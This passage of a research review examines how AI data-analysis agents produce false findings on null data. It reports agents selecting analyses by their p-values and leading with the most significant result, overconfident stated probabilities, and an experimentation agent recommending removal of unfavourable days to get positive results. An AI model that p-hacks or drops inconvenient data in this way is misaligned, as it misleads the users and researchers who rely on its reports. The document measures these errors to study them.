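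The reason it works is visible in the formula for a single unit. Let m₁ and m₀ be the model's predictions of the unit's outcome with and without treatment, and let Y be the outcome that actually occurs. With equal odds of treatment and control, the unit's contribution to the estimate is

treated: (m₁ − m₀) + 2(Y − m₁)

untreated: (m₁ − m₀) − 2(Y − m₀)

Averaging the two possibilities gives the unit's outcome with treatment minus its outcome without treatment. The predictions cancel, however inaccurate they are, so the average is zero if the treatment has no effect.

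This cancellation requires the predictions to be independent of the random assignment. An agent that compares ten programs on the complete data can pick the one whose prediction errors happen to differ most between the treated and untreated groups, and that difference then looks like a treatment effect. The timing rule prevents this by making the agent commit to its program before it sees the next batch's assignments. He and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased whatever search strategy the agent uses, and that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

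To confirm that the order of events made the difference, the researchers took the programs that agents had proposed under the rule, tested each on the complete data and reported the most significant result. The false-positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

To use the rule, a researcher must receive the data in batches or hold some back, and must have randomised data from before the experiment, such as a pilot, for the first prediction models. The rule also assumes that every batch estimates the same effect. If an agent switched the outcome from employment to health halfway through, the final average would mix two different effects.

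### Why the rates range from about 10% to 98%

Most of the gap in false-positive rates between the two experiments comes from whether agents could choose the outcome and the group of people to study. In the experiments by He and colleagues, all ten programs estimated the same effect on the same outcome for the same units, so their p-values tended to rise and fall together. Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 40% of the time. The observed rate was 11.1%, close to what two independent tests would give. In the job-support trial, an agent could switch to a different outcome or group, which brings in largely new random variation each time. Matching GPT-6-Luna's 98% rate would take about 76 independent tests.

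The request also differed. He and colleagues asked whether an effect was significant, and "no" is a natural answer to that question, whereas the job-support trial required the agent to supply a compelling finding. But a more demanding request could not have raised the rate much in their experiments, because always reporting the most significant program gave a rate of at most 12.1%. The request matters more when the agent has many options. In its significant reports, Claude Opus 5.5 said it had run a median of 378 tests. That many tests would produce a small p-value in almost any null dataset, yet it led with one only 54% of the time. The rate therefore depends heavily on how readily an agent puts its most significant result first.

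Both experiments score the reported p-value or its equivalent, so scoring does not explain the gap between them. The choice of scoring rule does affect how the models in the job-support trial compare. If a report counts as a false positive only when it leads with p ≤ 0.05 and its opening gives no concrete reason for doubt, the rates across the table's combined columns are about 83% for GPT-6-Luna, 62% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 23% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 19% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two Claude models look much better on this measure because their reports often open by rejecting their own finding. Such an opening can help users only if they read the text instead of just copying the p-value.

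Scoring the agent's verdict can also reveal errors that can't be seen from the p-value alone. Rewolinski and colleagues found that some agents computed a high p-value on shuffled data, misread it as strong evidence and answered "yes".

### What a simulated trial leaves out

The job-support trial came with a codebook that named a suitable statistical test. Real data often come without such guidance, and an agent can then reach a false conclusion even without searching for a significant result. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with its purity. A few extreme data points made a linear regression highly significant, while a rank-based test found no significant association. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified the extreme points but ran the linear regression anyway and reported a discovery. The benchmark marks this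 as wrong because it disagrees with the experts' reference analysis. This is weaker evidence than a simulation provides, since nobody knows for certain that the association is absent.

A simulated trial also has no user who hopes for a particular answer and keeps asking. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports on an agent that helps people run live product experiments, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a product. The experimenters wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended ways to get them, such as removing data from unfavourable days. One experimenter asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove a date. The team now audits completed sessions for such requests. These observations show that the behaviour occurs in practice, but not how often it produces a false finding, because the true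 effects are unknown.

Analysts have further choices while an experiment is still running. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) points out that an analyst can check the results every day and stop as soon as they favour launching the product. Each extra look adds another chance of a false positive. In the job-support trial, the sample size was fixed and the agent saw all the data at once.

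Agents can also notice when data look artificial. In early tests, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents subsamples of a dataset without updating the sample sizes in the codebook. The agents noticed the mismatch and spent part of the analysis trying to resolve it. To check whether simulated data had affected the agents' behaviour, the researchers repeated the experiment with placebo treatments in data from three published studies.

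## Real datasets with the signal removed

Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna 102 datasets with placebo treatments, drawn from three published economics experiments. It led with a finding that had p ≤ 0.05 on 99 of them (97.1%), nearly the same as its 98% rate on the simulated job-support trial.

### Placebo treatments in three published experiments

The researchers made 34 datasets from each of three experiments. They reassigned the real treatment labels in two and invented a treatment for the third, a consumer survey.

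| Participants | Treatment in the codebook | Placebo | Reports leading with p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of a large employer | Wellness programme, with surveys one and two years later | Real labels reassigned | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Mothers working in public schools | Video on how job choices affect income and pensions, with surveys straight afterwards and two months later | Real labels reassigned | 33 of 34 (97.1%) |
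| US adults in an online panel | Module on how markets for everyday goods work, with one survey | Label invented | 32 of 34 (94.1%) |

Any real effects of the wellness programme remain in the outcomes. But its participants are now spread at random across the placebo groups, so the effects add noise and favour neither group.

The prompt was the same as in the simulated trial, but without the programme's name, so it again asked for a compelling finding. All three experiments had preregistered analysis plans, but the researchers did not give them to the agent because a plan would have restricted its choices. The 97.1% therefore applies to an agent working without a plan.

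As in the simulation, the agent's choice of analysis depended heavily on the p-value. The researchers reran the agent on subsamples of the wellness data. It chose its original analysis again in 27% of the subsamples where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original, and in 1% of the others. For the consumer survey, the figures were 11% and 0.7%. The median selection multiplier across the three experiments was 15.

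Only GPT-6-Luna was given this test, and it had the highest false-positive rate of the four models in the simulated trial. The result rules out artificial data as the main reason for that high rate, but it doesn't show how often the other models would report a placebo effect in real data.

Placebo labels alone do not produce high rates of false findings. When the agents that He and colleagues tested analysed fake treatments in real data, their rate was only 11.1%.

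### Shuffling every column

Rewolinski and colleagues removed more of the signal and asked a more neutral question. They used eleven datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs data from published studies with yes-or-no research questions, such as whether footballers with dark skin are more likely to receive red cards than those with light skin. They created null data by shuffling each column independently.

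The agent was GPT-5.2-Codex, an older OpenAI model. It wrote and ran its own analysis, then gave a score from 0 (a strong "No") to 100 (a strong "Yes") with an explanation. Its instructions were to consider statistical significance and to answer "No" when evidence of a relationship was lacking.

For each dataset, the researchers ran the agent 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. Every run included one of five changes that shouldn't affect a competent analyst, such as extra irrelevant columns, generic column names or an opening statement that favoured one answer. The type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on every dataset, so they pooled the runs.

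They then applied two checks. The Yes check tests whether the agent's average score on the real data is reliably above 50. It resamples the 100 scores with replacement 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of those samples that average 50 or less. A dataset passes if p is below 0.05. This p-value reflects only the variation in the agent's answers, so running the agent more often on the same data makes the average score more precise but adds no evidence about footballers.

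The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with the scores on shuffled data:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_null are smoothed distributions of the two sets of scores, and the integral runs from 0 to 100. At each score the formula takes the lower of the two curves, so OVL is the area under both. It is 0 if the two distributions don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if OVL is below 0.2.

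The overlap also determines how well anyone can tell from a single score whether it came from real or shuffled data. If both are equally likely, the best possible guessing rule will be wrong with probability OVL/2.

| Question | Shuffled data, mean (SD) | Real data, mean (SD) | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 (5.7) | 69.9 (3.5) | 0.000 | Both |
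| Do modern humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 (16.5) | 93.9 (6.6) | 0.019 | Both |
| Are dark-skinned footballers more likely to get red cards? | 23.2 (5.4) | 64.3 (9.8) | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 (10.9) | 70.0 (6.7) | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 (5.8) | 53.5 (16.4) | 0.102 | Both |
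| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 (11.1) | 55.8 (19.9) | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin group wins a contest? | 24.5 (4.4) | 29.9 (5.1) | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 (4.7) | 27.6 (9.0) | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 (5.3) | 21.4 (10.4) | 0.681 | Neither |
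| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 (19.1) | 20.5 (14.8) | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others' choices vary with culture and age? | 31.9 (19.7) | 34.5 (16.6) | 0.842 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. On each of the five that failed, the agent's average answer to the real data leaned towards "No". On the remaining dataset, about schools, the agent leaned towards "Yes", but its scores on the real data were not clearly separate from its scores on noise.

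The abstract combines the last two groups into six datasets on which "an affirmative conclusion is not well-supported". Because these are real datasets, where nobody knows the true answer for certain, and the agent did not usually claim an effect on five of the six, 6 in 11 is not a false-positive rate.

### Mortgages and school results

The mortgage and school datasets show why the researchers use two checks. The agent's average scores on the real data were similar, 53.5 for mortgages and 55.8 for schools, and both datasets passed the Yes check (p = 0.023 and p = 0.002). But the overlap between scores on real and shuffled data was 0.102 for mortgages and 0.280 for schools, so someone guessing which kind of data a score came from would be wrong about 5% and 14% of the time, respectively.

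The averages don't explain this difference, because the gap between real and shuffled data is larger for schools (39 points) than for mortgages (24 points). But scores on the real school data varied widely, and some fell in the range typical of shuffled data.

Rewolinski and colleagues interpret a result like this as a sign that the "Yes" may not be grounded in the data. The table suggests a milder reading, that the agent answered inconsistently about the real schools but rarely reported an effect in the shuffled data. The scores on the shuffled data had a mean of 17.3 and a standard deviation of 11.1, so no more than about a tenth of them can have reached 50, whatever the shape of their distribution. Most of the overlap must therefore come from runs on the real data that answered "No".

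The classification also depends on the threshold, which is 0.2 here but is the user's choice. At 0.1 the mortgage data would fail the Overlap check, and at 0.3 the school data would pass it.

Both datasets also needed many runs for a stable classification. For eight of the eleven datasets, 5 to 10 runs gave the same classification as the full set at least 95% of the time. For schools, agreement stayed below 50% until about 50 runs. The mortgage classification became stable only near 100 runs. The full set that defined the correct answer was itself only 100 runs, so another 100 might give a different classification. Two or three runs can be misleading, because if they all score above 50, every resampled average does too, and the Yes check gives p ≈ 0.0001.

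A single run could produce a "Yes" on any of the eleven datasets. Even on the red-card data, which passed both checks, 14% of the agent's runs did not answer "Yes". Human analysts varied more. Three data scientists scored 29 research teams' reports on the same data from an earlier study, and 24% did not reach a "Yes".

A dataset can pass both checks even if the effect is not real. If a sample contains a strong correlation purely by chance, as some of Kucharski's columns of noise did, an agent would find it on nearly every run, and shuffling would destroy it. The scores would then be high on the original data and low on the shuffled data. The checks measure whether an agent's answer depends reliably on the dataset, so they cannot rule out a correlation that arose by chance in that sample.

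### How often the agent answered "Yes" to noise

On shuffled data, the agent's average score was on the "No" side for all eleven questions, from 7.2 for instructors' beauty to 31.9 for children's reliance on others. Some individual answers were still a strong "Yes", particularly on the data about children, affairs and tooth loss, where the scores varied most.

Rewolinski and colleagues give means and standard deviations, but not the share of runs on shuffled data that scored 50 or more. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean, caps that share at 18% over all the runs and at about 10% on seven of the datasets. The true shares are probably lower, since only an unusually lopsided distribution would reach these limits.

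This is far below the 97.1% in the placebo test, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to how the signal was removed. GPT-5.2-Codex answered a fixed question, was explicitly allowed to say "No", and was scored on its verdict. GPT-6-Luna had to produce a finding, could choose among many outcomes and groups, and was scored on the finding's p-value.

### Two causes of strong "Yes" answers

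The researchers read the explanations for "Yes" answers on shuffled data and attributed the vast majority of those answers to one or both of two errors.

One error was reading a high p-value as strong evidence. In one run on the shuffled affairs data, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children reported an affair in the past year (p = 0.78). A regression that controlled for age, religiousness, marital satisfaction and other factors gave p = 0.87. Neither result is evidence of a difference, but the agent concluded that having children was associated with fewer affairs and gave a score of 80.

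Both of the agent's tests gave the same clear result, but it drew the opposite conclusion. Correcting for multiple tests would not prevent this mistake, because the agent had not picked the most favourable test.

The other error was to run several tests and rely on the most favourable. One run used the shuffled data on 629 children at eight sites, who had watched other people choose between options. The agent fitted one regression for whether children copied anyone, and another for whether those who did copied the majority. Age had no significant effect in either regression (p ≈ 0.50 and p ≈ 0.76), and site had none in the first. In the second, several sites differed significantly (smallest p ≈ 0.006). The agent called this strong evidence of cultural variation and gave a score of 70.

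Two regressions with age and eight sites contain 16 such tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.006 or less would be about 9%, so the result is not very surprising if the data are only noise. Several significant sites are weaker evidence than they seem, because a regression of this kind normally compares every site with the same reference site, and an unusual result at that site can make several comparisons significant together. The question also covered both culture and age, which made it easier to count a result for one of them as a partial "Yes".

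A separate experiment suggests that an analysis's final conclusion varies more between runs than the steps leading to it. The experiment ran BLADE's own agent system repeatedly on ten of the real datasets and used a language model to rate how similar the analyses were at each step. The choice of main variables varied least, and the choice of controls and statistical model varied more.

### Asking an agent how stable its answer is

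Running an agent 200 times on every question is expensive, so a user might instead want to know how far to trust a single answer. Rewolinski and colleagues had another instance of GPT-5.2-Codex read each analysis, its code and its conclusion. It then estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a higher score. They compared this estimate with the share of the other runs that did score higher.

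The rank correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, whatever the analysis. For the run that scored 80 on the shuffled affairs data, an accurate estimate would have been 13 or less, because the mean and spread of scores on that dataset mean that at most 13% of runs can have scored 80 or more.

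A reviewer could also have partly solved the task while ignoring the analysis. Within any one dataset, the higher a run's score, the fewer other runs exceed it, so a reviewer who used only the score to predict that number could have ranked the dataset's runs correctly.

### Shuffled columns compared with placebo labels

Shuffling every column can create implausible rows. In the affairs data, it can pair the youngest respondents with the longest marriages. In the tooth-loss data, it can produce rows with more missing teeth than sockets examined. An agent that notices such rows might become more cautious than with ordinary data, which would make its false-positive rate look too low.

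Shuffling can also hide an agent's statistical mistakes. Real datasets often contain several rows for one person or animal, and an agent that treats those rows as independent will get p-values that are too small. Shuffling separates the related values, so the same faulty test becomes roughly correct. It also removes confounding. Schools with fewer students per teacher may be in richer districts, and an agent could mistake the effect of wealth for an effect of class size. In the shuffled data, wealth is no longer related to class size or to the outcome.

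Placebo labels leave the rest of the data intact, so the agent faces most of the difficulties of ordinary data. Little in the data would reveal that the treatment is fake, except that it lacks the effects a real treatment ought to have. None of the codebooks mentioned the reassignment, and each described the placebo randomisation as the researchers had carried it out. But the method suits questions about treatments that an experimenter could have assigned at random. It keeps the difficulties of an experiment but not those of an observational study, because random labels have no confounders.

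Rewolinski and colleagues also tried a null between these two, leaving the predictors unchanged and replacing the outcome with random draws from a normal distribution. In 25 runs per dataset, all eleven datasets failed both checks. The agent's usual "No" therefore did not depend on scrambled background variables. This null has a different flaw, since it turns a yes-or-no outcome, such as mortgage approval, into a column of decimals.

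### Memorised studies

A language model may have read about a published dataset during training and could then answer from memory. *DSGym*, which presents a framework for testing data-science agents, reports that a substantial portion of the tasks in existing benchmarks can be solved without the data. BLADE's datasets come from published papers and textbooks, and Rewolinski and colleagues list possible memorisation as a limitation.

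In the shuffled-data study, an agent that relied on memory would tend to give the published answer on both real and shuffled data. This would raise the overlap, so the Overlap check should detect it. The results show little sign of reliance on memory where the agent answered "Yes" most consistently. On the question about instructors' beauty, its average score fell from 69.9 on the real data to 7.2 on the shuffled data, so it was clearly responding to the data. Memory might still have determined the answer in borderline cases such as mortgages.

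Gunsilius and colleagues tried to keep the agents from recognizing the experiments. They chose recent ones that were not especially famous, removed names and free-text answers, renamed every variable and changed the years. They then searched the logs of all 24,542 sessions, including the reruns on subsamples, for the original authors and titles, and found no mention of them.

The search is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because an agent can recognise a study without naming it. The minimum-wage application uses data from a famous 1994 paper by David Card and Alan Krueger. GPT-6-Luna named Card and Krueger in 1 of 3,000 reruns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named them in 18.7% of its reruns, and in 10.6% after the researchers disguised the data.

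Recognising the dataset did not seem to change Claude's behaviour much. Its selection multiplier was 1.00 on the original minimum-wage data and 1.01 on the disguised version, so in neither case did it show signs of favouring analyses with low p-values. It also did not lead with the most statistically compelling result in about 97% of reruns on the original data and 98% on the disguised data.

Remembering the original study also helps an agent less when the treatment is a placebo. An agent that remembered the wellness study might look first at the outcomes the original authors had emphasised, but reassigning the labels removed any effect on those outcomes too. To report p ≤ 0.05, the agent would still have to find a chance difference in the relabelled data.

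## False findings and missed effects measured on the same agents

Liu measured both kinds of error on the same four agents by giving them simulated stock returns with and without a real predictor and scoring their verdicts instead of their p-values. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol, GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025.

### The forecasting task

Each dataset contained 700 months of returns and eight unnamed candidate predictors. The agent had to build a model that it believed would forecast later returns better than the historical mean, the average of all returns so far. It wrote and ran its own Python code, with a limit of 40 calls, and ended with one of three verdicts: its model would beat the historical mean (the only verdict counted as positive), its model would not, or it had found no predictability and was stopping.

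At most one of the eight predictors was real. When there was one, the next month's return was

r(t+1) = μ + βx(t) + ε(t+1)

where x is the predictor, ε is a random shock and β sets the strength of the signal. Liu measured strength by R², the share of the variance in returns that the predictor explains, and set it to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1%. The other candidates had no relation to returns.

Even the strongest signal, with an R² of 1%, is hard to detect. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. Over 700 months, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard error of about 0.038, so the real predictor's correlation is typically about 2.6 standard errors from zero. The strongest of eight noise predictors has a correlation more than 1.7 standard errors from zero in half of all datasets. Signals this weak can still be worth finding, because very small R² values can bring investors large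 improvements in portfolio performance (Campbell and Thompson, 2008, *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*).

All four agents analysed the same 350 datasets. Of these, 110 were null and the other 240 had a predictor at one of the three strengths, with 80 datasets for each strength. For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same data, regressing returns on each of the eight predictors and on the average return over the previous 12 months, then applying Holm's correction for nine tests.

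When the data contained a real predictor, a positive verdict counted as a detection even if the agent had picked the wrong variable. An agent answering at random would therefore score some detections, so an agent's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate.

### Verdicts with and without a real predictor

| | Positive verdicts on null data | Positive verdicts at R² = 1% |
|---|---|---|
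| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% |

The prompt did not ask for any significance level, so the agents did not violate an instruction by exceeding 5%. The conventional test did aim for 5%. Its 8% is about 9 of 110 datasets, and a test with a true 5% error rate would reach or exceed that count about one time in ten. The test may also be slightly too lenient. Campbell and Thompson explain that the standard t-test can have the wrong error rate when a predictor changes slowly and its shocks are correlated with returns, and some of Liu's datasets had both features.

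Qwen3-32B's answers barely changed with the signal. It answered "yes" on 40% of the 80 null datasets that Liu generated in the same way as the signal datasets, and on 44% of the datasets with the strongest signal. The three commercial agents did respond to the signal, and Terra detected it in 84% of datasets, 28 percentage points more than the conventional test. But Terra also reported a winning forecast on null data more than five times as often as the test did.

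### Comparing detection at equal false-positive rates

Any test detects more real effects at a looser significance level. To find out whether the agents were better than the test at distinguishing real effects from noise, Liu loosened the test to match each agent's false-positive rate, then compared detection rates. Opus, for example, reported false positives on 36% of the 80 comparable null datasets, so Liu chose the significance level at which the test also rejected on 36% of null datasets and measured how often it detected a 1% signal.

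Liu did this in two ways, once with newly simulated data (including 8,000 null datasets) and once with the datasets the agents had analysed. The test's detection rates below are calculated from the differences Liu reports, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Agent | False-positive rate to match | Agent's detection rate | Test's detection rate, fresh data | Test's detection rate, same data |
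|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 74% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 16% | 57% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 42% | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 44% | 86% | 70% |

Terra's 28-point lead becomes a 3-point deficit on fresh data and an 11-point lead on the same data. For all three commercial agents, the 95% intervals for the difference include zero under both methods. The intervals are wide, though, with Terra's running from 13 points behind the test to 24 points ahead. These three agents might therefore still be somewhat better or worse than the test, while Qwen3-32B is clearly worse.

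The two methods give different results because the agents' null datasets were unusually misleading. At least one of the eight predictors was significant at the 5% level before correction in 51% of them, compared with 39% of the freshly simulated ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The fresh-data comparison therefore probably favours the test, because it allows the test a 36% false-positive rate on ordinary noise, whereas Opus had that rate on more misleading noise. The same-data comparison avoids this problem but uses only 80 null datasets. The agents' raw false-positive rates might also have been lower on more typical noise.

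The task also suits the test, because the only real effect is linear and comes from one predictor, which is the kind of effect the regressions test for. An agent therefore gains nothing from being able to find curves or interactions.

An earlier paper, *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), measured both false findings and missed effects on agents built on older models, using shuffled columns as null data and allowing a 10% false-positive rate. It treated the detection rate of any agent that clearly exceeded this limit as invalid. The paper's own system, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, confirmed about 84% of true hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune protein, but also 78% of the null ones. Discarding the 84% prevents anyone from mistaking it for skill, while matching false-positive rates, as Liu does, can also show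 whether a permissive agent has any skill.

### Asking for a 5% standard

Liu then added one sentence to the prompt, instructing the agent to give a positive verdict only if it would reject the hypothesis of no out-of-sample predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". The agent could choose which test to use. The three commercial agents analysed the null and 1% datasets again under this rule. Because OpenAI might have changed its models since the main experiment, Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, and their new rates are the baseline here.

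| Agent | False-positive rate, without → with the sentence | Detection rate at R² = 1%, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on null data changed from positive to negative and none changed the other way. It is still uncertain whether the sentence keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, because the 95% interval for Opus extends to 8%.

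A stricter standard unavoidably reduces detection, and Opus lost about as much as a conventional test would. Its false-positive rate on the 80 comparable null datasets was now 3.8%. A conventional test with that rate detects about 39% of the 1% signals, while Opus detected 45%.

Sol and Terra fell further below the test's detection rate. Neither had any false positives on those 80 datasets, so Liu could not set the test to exactly the same false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detects about 25% of the signals, compared with 6% for Sol and 15% for Terra. Either these two agents applied a much stricter standard than the one requested, or they judged the evidence less well than the test did. Zero false positives in 80 datasets is too little information to tell which. If they were too strict, the phrase "out-of-sample" may be one reason, because showing that a model will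 forecast new data is harder than showing a correlation in existing data.

A single accuracy score would almost completely hide the sentence's effect on Opus. On an equal mix of null datasets and 1% datasets, Opus would be right 70% of the time without the sentence and 71% with it. But per 100 datasets of each kind, its false findings would fall from 34 to 3, while its missed effects would rise from 26 to 55. P-Bench, Miao and colleagues' benchmark of how well agents test hypotheses, scores agents by the share of tasks on which they correctly reject or retain the null hypothesis. GPT-5.4 was right on 58.3% of the harder tasks, but this score does not show how many of its errors were false findings.

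Stricter instructions have also had uneven effects on how models judge research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether machine-learning proposals were methodologically sound, using peer reviewers' scores as the reference. Telling the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong reduced average approvals of unsound proposals from 74.0% to 19.9%, and of sound ones from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4's approvals of sound proposals fell from 74.6% to zero. Claude Opus 4.6's judgments improved overall, as its approvals of unsound proposals fell from 71.8% to 27.8% while it still approved 66.4% of the sound ones.

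### A sentence about earlier research

The agents' verdicts also depended on what they were told about other people's findings. In a separate experiment, Liu gave the commercial agents 160 datasets, some null and some with a signal, under three versions of the prompt. One was neutral, one added that prior research indicated a genuine signal, and one added that market timing was very unlikely to work.

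| Agent | Positive verdicts, sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

These datasets came from recycled historical values in which some models had found repeated sequences. Terra exploited the repeats more often under the neutral and optimistic prompts than under the sceptical one. To check how much this could matter, Liu recoded every run in which this happened in the direction that would most shrink the effect. The gap between Terra's optimistic and sceptical rates fell from 53 points to 42, so the repeats cannot explain most of it.

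Responding to the optimistic sentence can be reasonable, because someone with good reason to expect a signal needs less new evidence to believe in one. But the sentence also raised the rate of positive verdicts on null data, where its claim about prior research was false. A user who supplies such a sentence and then treats the verdict as independent support for the earlier research counts that research twice.

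### Repeated runs and stated probabilities

Liu ran each agent three times on each of 20 null datasets and 20 datasets with a 1% signal. All three verdicts agreed on 80% of the null datasets for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. On the datasets with a signal, they agreed on 85%, 70% and 70%, respectively. Qwen3-32B's verdicts agreed on 45% of the null datasets and 15% of those with a signal, compared with the 25% expected if each verdict were a fair coin flip.

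A majority vote over repeated runs would remove only some of Opus's false positives, because variation between runs on the same dataset accounts for just 26% of the variance in its verdicts. The rest comes from differences between datasets. When a noise predictor happens to look strong, the same misleading pattern is there in every run. For Sol and Terra, variation between runs accounts for 41% and 46%, so a vote might help them more.

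Each agent also stated the probability that its model would beat the historical mean over the next 360 months, which it could not see. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the 5% sentence, the verdict was positive exactly when this probability was at least 50%. That threshold is much easier to meet than significance at the 5% level, which helps explain the high false-positive rates.

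With the 5% sentence, the verdict and the probability still matched in 557 of 570 runs. This is odd, because a significance threshold should not change a forecast. An analyst can believe, without contradiction, that a model has a 60% chance of winning and that the evidence falls short of the 5% standard. But when the sentence turned a "yes" into a "no", the agent usually also stated a probability below 50%, although the data were the same. The stated probability seems to depend more on the verdict than on a separate assessment of the evidence.

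The stated probabilities were also too high. After a positive verdict, Opus gave its model a 59% chance of winning on average, but the model won 41% of the time. The figures were 69% and 48% for Sol, 66% and 35% for Terra, and 54% and 8% for Qwen3-32B. In Liu's analysis, the stated probability added almost nothing to the verdict in predicting which models would win.

A model that loses to the historical mean is not always a false finding. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, a working-paper version of their study, Campbell and Thompson showed that a variable that genuinely predicts returns is still quite likely to forecast poorly for long periods. They measure performance by an out-of-sample R²:

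R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

Here r is the actual return, r̂ is the model's forecast and r̄ is the historical mean at the time. A positive value means the model had smaller squared errors than the historical mean.

Liu used this measure to calculate a user's gain from adopting an agent's model after a positive verdict and using the historical mean otherwise. With a 1% signal, the average out-of-sample R² was 0.16% to 0.17% from following the commercial agents, 0.23% from following the conventional test, and −5.74% from following Qwen3-32B. On null data, following any of the four agents was worse on average than always using the mean.

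### How many positive verdicts are true

How likely a positive verdict is to be true depends on both error rates and on how many of the questions put to the agent involve a real effect. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made this argument about published research. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, writes it as a formula, which in terms of the two rates is

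share of positive verdicts that are true = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of questions with a real effect, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate.

Suppose a researcher gives Opus 1,000 forecasting questions, of which 100 have a real predictor with an R² of 1%. Under the neutral prompt, Opus detects 74 of the 100 and reports false findings on 306 (34%) of the other 900, so about 20% of its 380 positive verdicts are true. With the 5% sentence, it detects 45 and reports 27 false findings, so about 63% of its 72 positive verdicts are true. The researcher misses 29 more real effects with the sentence but avoids 279 false findings.

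The share of negative verdicts that miss a real effect changes much less, from about 4% under the neutral prompt to about 6% with the sentence. Both shares are low because most of the questions have no effect to miss.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that one question in ten has a real effect:

| Questions with a real effect | Opus, neutral prompt | Opus, 5% sentence | Conventional test | Perfect detection, 5% false positives |
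|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 69% | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| 1 in 4 | 42% | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 63% | 44% | 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 44% | 27% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 13% | 7% | 17% |

Under the neutral prompt, nearly one question in three must have a real effect for most of Opus's positive verdicts to be true. With the sentence, that requirement falls to one in 16. The last column gives a ceiling that Pollanen derives for any test with a 5% false-positive rate. More data can raise the detection rate to 100%, but at least 31% of the findings will still be false if only one question in ten has a real effect.

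The 63% is uncertain because it relies on 3 false positives in 110 datasets. The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1% to 8%, and the share of true verdicts would be 83% at the low end and 38% at the high end. The calculation also assumes that all real effects have an R² of 1%. Weaker effects would lower the share because they are harder to detect. All of these rates come from one forecasting task, so they may not hold for other tasks, such as analysing a medical trial.

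An agent's positive verdicts can be mostly true even if it misses most real effects. With the 5% sentence, Terra's positive verdicts would be true about as often as Opus's (15 detections and 9 false findings per 1,000 questions, or 63%), but Terra would find only a third as many real effects. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen3-32B's positive verdicts would be true 12% of the time, barely more than the 10% of questions that have a real effect.

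Nobody knows the right starting share for real return predictors, and studies of published predictors give conflicting impressions. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (Chen, 2021) estimates that at least 75% of published findings about which stocks earn higher returns are true. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined 29 published predictors of the return on the whole stock market, a task closer to Liu's. More than a third were no longer statistically significant with data through 2021, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample.

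Both studies cover predictors that had already passed a test and been published, whereas π is the share of real effects among all the candidates an agent might examine. The share of real effects can differ widely between these two groups. If researchers had used planned tests with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, 75% of their significant findings would be true even if only 16% of the candidates they tested were real.

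The starting share can also vary between questions in the same batch. Pollanen considers a field in which half the hypotheses have a 2% chance of being true and the other half an 18% chance, averaging 10%. If Opus tested this mixture with the 5% sentence, 63% of its positive verdicts would still be true overall, but the share would be 77% for the more plausible hypotheses and 23% for the less plausible ones.

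## Why agents miss real interactions

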